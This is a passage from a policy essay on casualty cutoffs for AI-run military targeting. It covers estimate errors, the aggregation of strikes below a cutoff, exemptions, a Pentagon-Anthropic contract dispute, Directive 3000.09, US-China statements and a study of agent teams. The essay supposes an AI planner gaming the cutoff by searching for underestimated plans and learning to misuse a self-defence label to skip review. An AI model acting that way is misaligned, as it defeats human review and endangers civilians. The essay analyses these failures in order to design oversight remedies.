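Suppose every version of an attack plan would cause 8 casualties, and the cutoff is 5. Because the estimates are imperfect, each version has a 10% chance of getting an estimate of 5 or less. If the errors in the estimates are unrelated, a human planner who tries two versions has a 19% chance of finding one that passes, and software that tries 20 has an 88% chance. The software would then submit the version with the largest underestimate, and the log would look like an ordinary search for a safer plan. Some of that searching is desirable, since planners reduce harm by trying other weapons and times. But no one can tell from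 the estimate alone whether a plan is safer or its casualties were underestimated.

Errors that many strikes share are a separate danger. Suppose 1,000 strikes each have an estimate of 4 casualties, and the true number in each is equally likely to be 0 or 8. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total has about a 95% chance of being between 3,750 and 4,250. But if one flaw makes every estimate too low, for instance because the software assumes that families have left whenever their phones go dead, the total is 8,000.

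Human analysts share errors too, because they use the same population tables and method. But they bring different local knowledge, and one of them may notice that the houses on a street are full. An AI-run force might use copies of one model everywhere, with the advantage that engineers could correct a flaw in all of them at once if somebody found it.

### A thousand strikes below the cutoff

Even when estimates are accurate, a cutoff for each strike does not limit total casualties. With a cutoff of 5, a single strike with an estimate of 6 casualties would go up for review, but an AI-run force could carry out 1,000 strikes with an estimate of 4 each, for an expected total of 4,000, without any of them going up for review.

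Human forces have the same problem, as Israel's early campaign in Gaza showed. But preparing a strike used to take many hours of staff work, which limited how many strikes a headquarters could make below its cutoff. AI removes much of that limit. A cutoff that was tolerable at ten strikes a week could be reckless at 1,000 a day.

Khlaaf and West explain that engineers distinguish societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people at once, from individual risk, the probability that a given person will die in a year. A casualty cutoff deals only with large single events. If the 1,000 strikes all fell on a city of 100,000 people, the average resident would have a 4% chance of being killed or injured, and the cutoff would not limit that chance. Starr, by contrast, proposed limiting individual risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people.

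Lowering the cutoff isn't much of a solution. With a cutoff of 3, all 1,000 strikes would need higher-level review, which would take 500 hours. If they arrived in one day, the force would need 63 officers reviewing files for eight hours each, and those officers would probably start approving files in seconds.

The law doesn't fill the gap either, since its proportionality test applies mainly to individual attacks. Each of the 1,000 strikes might be lawful, but whether the whole campaign is worth 4,000 casualties is a policy question, and a cutoff for single strikes doesn't require anyone to answer it.

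### Exemptions and harms that the estimate leaves out

American special operators in Syria came to label most of their strikes as self-defence because it was quicker. An AI planner could learn the same habit without any cynicism. If its developers reward it for hitting targets quickly, and the self-defence label removes a delay, training will tend to favour the label wherever the rules can be read to allow it.

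Machines should arguably have a narrower exemption from collateral damage estimates than soldiers. Commanders skip estimates in self-defence because troops might die while they wait, but a force that loses an uncrewed aircraft loses only equipment. The exemption could therefore apply only when people are in danger. Some cases would still be hard, such as a drone protecting a convoy of human troops.

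Some grave decisions involve few or no civilian casualties. A strike on a remote radar station that warns a nuclear-armed state of missile attacks might have a collateral damage estimate of zero and still start a nuclear war. Because the estimate excludes enemy combatants, sinking a warship with 300 sailors aboard could also count as zero.

A coup might not raise the casualty estimate either, because armed drones could surround a parliament without firing a shot. A system that required human approval only above a casualty cutoff would then give no warning. In a conventional army, the leaders of a coup need many soldiers to go along with them, and some may refuse, but in an AI-run force they might need only the few people who control the software.

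Sensitive target review covers some of these dangers, but it relies on a commander to recognise them. Software can easily check whether a target is near a border, but it takes political judgement to recognise that a strike will humiliate a government into retaliating.

### Who can change the cutoff

Leaders can raise a casualty cutoff by order, as Israel's did on the first afternoon of the war in Gaza. In a human force, the order has to reach many people, some of whom may object. Pilots over Syria sometimes refused to bomb doubtful targets. In an AI-run force, changing one setting could raise the cutoff for every unit within minutes. Replacing the model could have a similar effect without any order about casualties. Drinkall argues that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

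A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests how difficult it would be for a supplier to build in limits that commanders can't lift. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

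Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

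Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for criticising the department's views on AI. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorised work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

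The dispute bears on who could enforce a casualty cutoff, though neither side was arguing about one. A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the limits to the law and government policy. Since the law sets no permitted number of casualties, a cutoff would be policy, and the department could raise or drop it, as it did in 2018.

The Pentagon has a democratic argument. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and by Starr's principle a company that builds a system shouldn't decide how much harm a country will accept. A military also has good reason to worry about software that its supplier might alter during a war. But the alternative here was a rule that one cabinet member had issued by directive, without the broad public deliberation Starr had in mind.

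A law would be harder to change than an order. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval is only an early stage in making a law.

### Approving the weapon instead of the strike

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Unlike casualty tiers, it requires senior officials to approve certain kinds of weapon, but not each attack.

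The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. The policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again before the military can field it, as must the under secretary for acquisition. The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that is broad enough to permit attacks no person has individually approved.

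| | Casualty tiers | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | One strike | A type of weapon |
| When | Before the attack | Before development and again before fielding |
| What triggers the review | An estimate above the cutoff | A new autonomous weapon, or a substantial change to an approved one |
| Main ways round it | Self-defence; no estimate | Defensive and non-lethal exemptions; a waiver for urgent need |

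Reviewing the weapon has advantages for an AI-run force, because there is time to test the software and a flaw can be found before it is repeated in 1,000 strikes. Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that it falls outside the original approval. A higher casualty cutoff isn't listed as a reason for another review, although it could change what the weapon does as much as new software would.

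The exemptions are fairly wide. Officials don't have to review weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed craft against incoming attacks if an operator supervises the weapons and the targets are objects. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber operations or to systems that aren't weapons. Software that picks targets or estimates casualties for a human commander may therefore not need this review, even if the commander approves everything it suggests.

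The review may also have been used very little. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense (2023), which also notes that the deputy secretary can waive most of it for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official declined to say whether any system had gone through it by early 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether the military had built no weapon of the relevant kind or the exemptions and waivers had covered everything. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

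An AI-run force would need to review both its weapons and its individual strikes, because the two reviews cover different risks. Officials approving a weapon can't account for a family that moves in next door to a target two years later, and by the time a strike needs approval, it is too late to find a fault in the software.

### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

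A commitment to a human role in every military decision would rule out almost any AI-run force, but a commitment to a human role only in launching major operations would allow one. An officer could meet the second commitment by ordering an offensive in the morning, then leave the software to choose and carry out 1,000 strikes by evening.

China's official account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called for the two countries to ensure AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

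Somebody would have to define "major". A casualty tier could supply part of the definition, but both countries would keep their estimates secret, so neither could check the other's. A list of targets that always need a human decision, such as nuclear forces, might be easier to agree on, but it would still be hard to verify. The two governments have places to discuss it. In September they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

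### Responsibility among agents and people

A large targeting system would probably divide the work among many AI agents, with one finding targets, another picking weapons and a third estimating casualties. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of division affects the behaviour of five Claude models.

In one test, the models had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the models had to choose how to trade missed cases against money. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight more.

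Teams of AI agents missed more sick patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team. The gap for the other four models ranged from about 1 to 36 points. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, and Mythos Preview had the smallest one in a second test, on recommending news articles.

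Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice dangerous results, and to try to fix the ones they noticed. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents.

Two of the attempted remedies resemble a military chain of approval, and neither closed the gap on the sepsis task. In one, a reviewer had to approve each agent's part. In the other, agents had to refer any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. The second probably failed because agents can refer only the problems they notice. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program who could change anyone's work.

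These were software tasks, all the models came from one company, and two of the four researchers work there, so the size of the gaps shouldn't be applied to weapons. But the same mechanism could plausibly make casualty tiers dangerous. One agent may correctly estimate the casualties for a building while no agent adds up the casualties for the street. A rule that sends strikes with more than 5 expected casualties to a human wouldn't prompt any agent to calculate that total.

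The person at the top of such a system may not be able to take responsibility either. Devitt argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to choose. People who were misinformed aren't to blame unless they kept themselves from finding out. A general who approves 50 files a day, using estimates he can't check, may not meet the condition of understanding the situation, even though his name is on every file.

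Devitt expects society to punish such operators anyway. They can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. Devitt also calls them "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military has put in an impossible position, as opposed to bad apples who commit crimes on purpose. A casualty tier, if used carelessly, could regularly put operators in this position, because it requires a person to approve the strikes with the highest expected casualties but doesn't ensure that the person is informed about them.

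More of the responsibility should probably fall on whoever sets the cutoff and the pace. A minister who chose a cutoff of 5 and knew the force would carry out 1,000 strikes could have calculated beforehand that thousands of casualties were possible. If the campaign wasn't worth the harm, then by Devitt's definitions a minister who foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it was reckless, and one who never considered it was negligent.

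### Testing the remedies

Some remedies for these problems already partly exist or have named supporters. The applications to AI-run forces in the right-hand column of the table are inferences from them.

| Remedy | Existing rule or proposal | Extension to AI-run forces |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | US civilian-protection staff sometimes argued against proposed strikes | A separate system, with its own data, estimates each chosen plan |
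| Cumulative limits | Israel's daily limit, dropped in October 2023 | A casualty allowance for each area and period |
| Random audits | Waldman and Paradis proposed automatic audits of strikes that skip the normal process | A random sample of all strikes below the cutoff |
| Comparison with outcomes | The 2010 joint study urged the US military to validate its estimating tools | The cutoff falls if estimates prove too low |
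| Refusal when data are missing | Directive 3000.09 makes weapons stop or ask an operator if they can't stay within set limits | A missing estimate counts as above the cutoff |
| Separate triggers | US sensitive target review | Fixed triggers for nuclear targets, new countries and force at home |

An independent estimate is good at catching plans that passed by luck. In the earlier example, software that tried 20 versions of an attack had an 88% chance of finding one that passed. If a second system with unrelated errors then estimated only the chosen version, the chance of passing both would be about 9%. The benefit disappears if both systems use the same faulty data, such as the outdated records behind the Minab school strike. Giving the second system new satellite images is therefore more useful than just buying a second model.

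A cumulative limit is the most direct answer to the aggregation problem. Suppose political leaders grant allowances of 100 expected casualties at a time. The 1,000 strikes with an estimate of 4 would use up 40 allowances, so the leaders would have to decide 40 times whether to continue the campaign. That would take far less time than 1,000 reviews, and each decision would concern the total harm, which does not appear in any single strike's file. But officers may come to treat an allowance as the number of casualties they are entitled to cause. Leaders can also abolish the limit, as Israel's military did in the first days of the war in Gaza. If the estimates are too low, each allowance will last too long, so casualties that investigators confirm should also count against it.

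Random audits take little time and are good at finding common errors. If 5% of the strikes below the cutoff had a serious mistake in the file, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and reviewing the sample would take 30 hours. Officers who reviewed the files before the strikes could also stop those in which they found serious mistakes. The planning software shouldn't be able to predict which files they will pick. But a sample of 60 would almost certainly miss a disaster that occurs once in 1,000 strikes, and auditors who see only the software's summary will find few errors.

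Comparing estimates with outcomes would show how many casualties a cutoff allows in practice. If investigators found that strikes with an estimate of 4 usually caused 8 casualties, an intended cutoff of 5 would require review of any estimate above 2. An AI-run force could make that correction automatically. The main obstacle is how long investigations take. Investigators in Mosul and Raqqa needed months or years to establish who had died, and an AI-run force could finish 1,000 strikes before anyone had visited the first site. Leaders could start with a low cutoff and a slow pace and raise both only as evidence came in, but a government that believes it is losing a war is unlikely to wait.

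A rule of refusing strikes when data are missing would have sent the March 2017 strike in west Mosul to a more senior officer, because planners had made no estimate for it. The rule wouldn't stop a confident mistake based on old imagery unless it also treated that imagery as missing data. An enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the sensors around a headquarters to shield it from attack. When troops face an urgent threat, the default could be a quick human decision instead of a refusal.

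Of these remedies, only separate triggers deal with escalation and coups. They should depend on facts that are easy to check, such as whether a target belongs to a nuclear arsenal or is in a country where the force has not yet fought. A request to raise the cutoff or remove a trigger could also count as a trigger.

Sending the decision upward is the wrong remedy for a coup, however. All casualty tiers rest on the assumption that the people at the top are more trustworthy, or at least better informed, than those below them. If a president or defence minister is trying to seize power, the system would refer the use of force at home to the person attempting the coup. Approval would have to come from outside the chain of command, perhaps from a court or the legislature, and the software would have to refuse to act without it. The armed forces would then have to accept a restriction that their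 own commander could not override, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.
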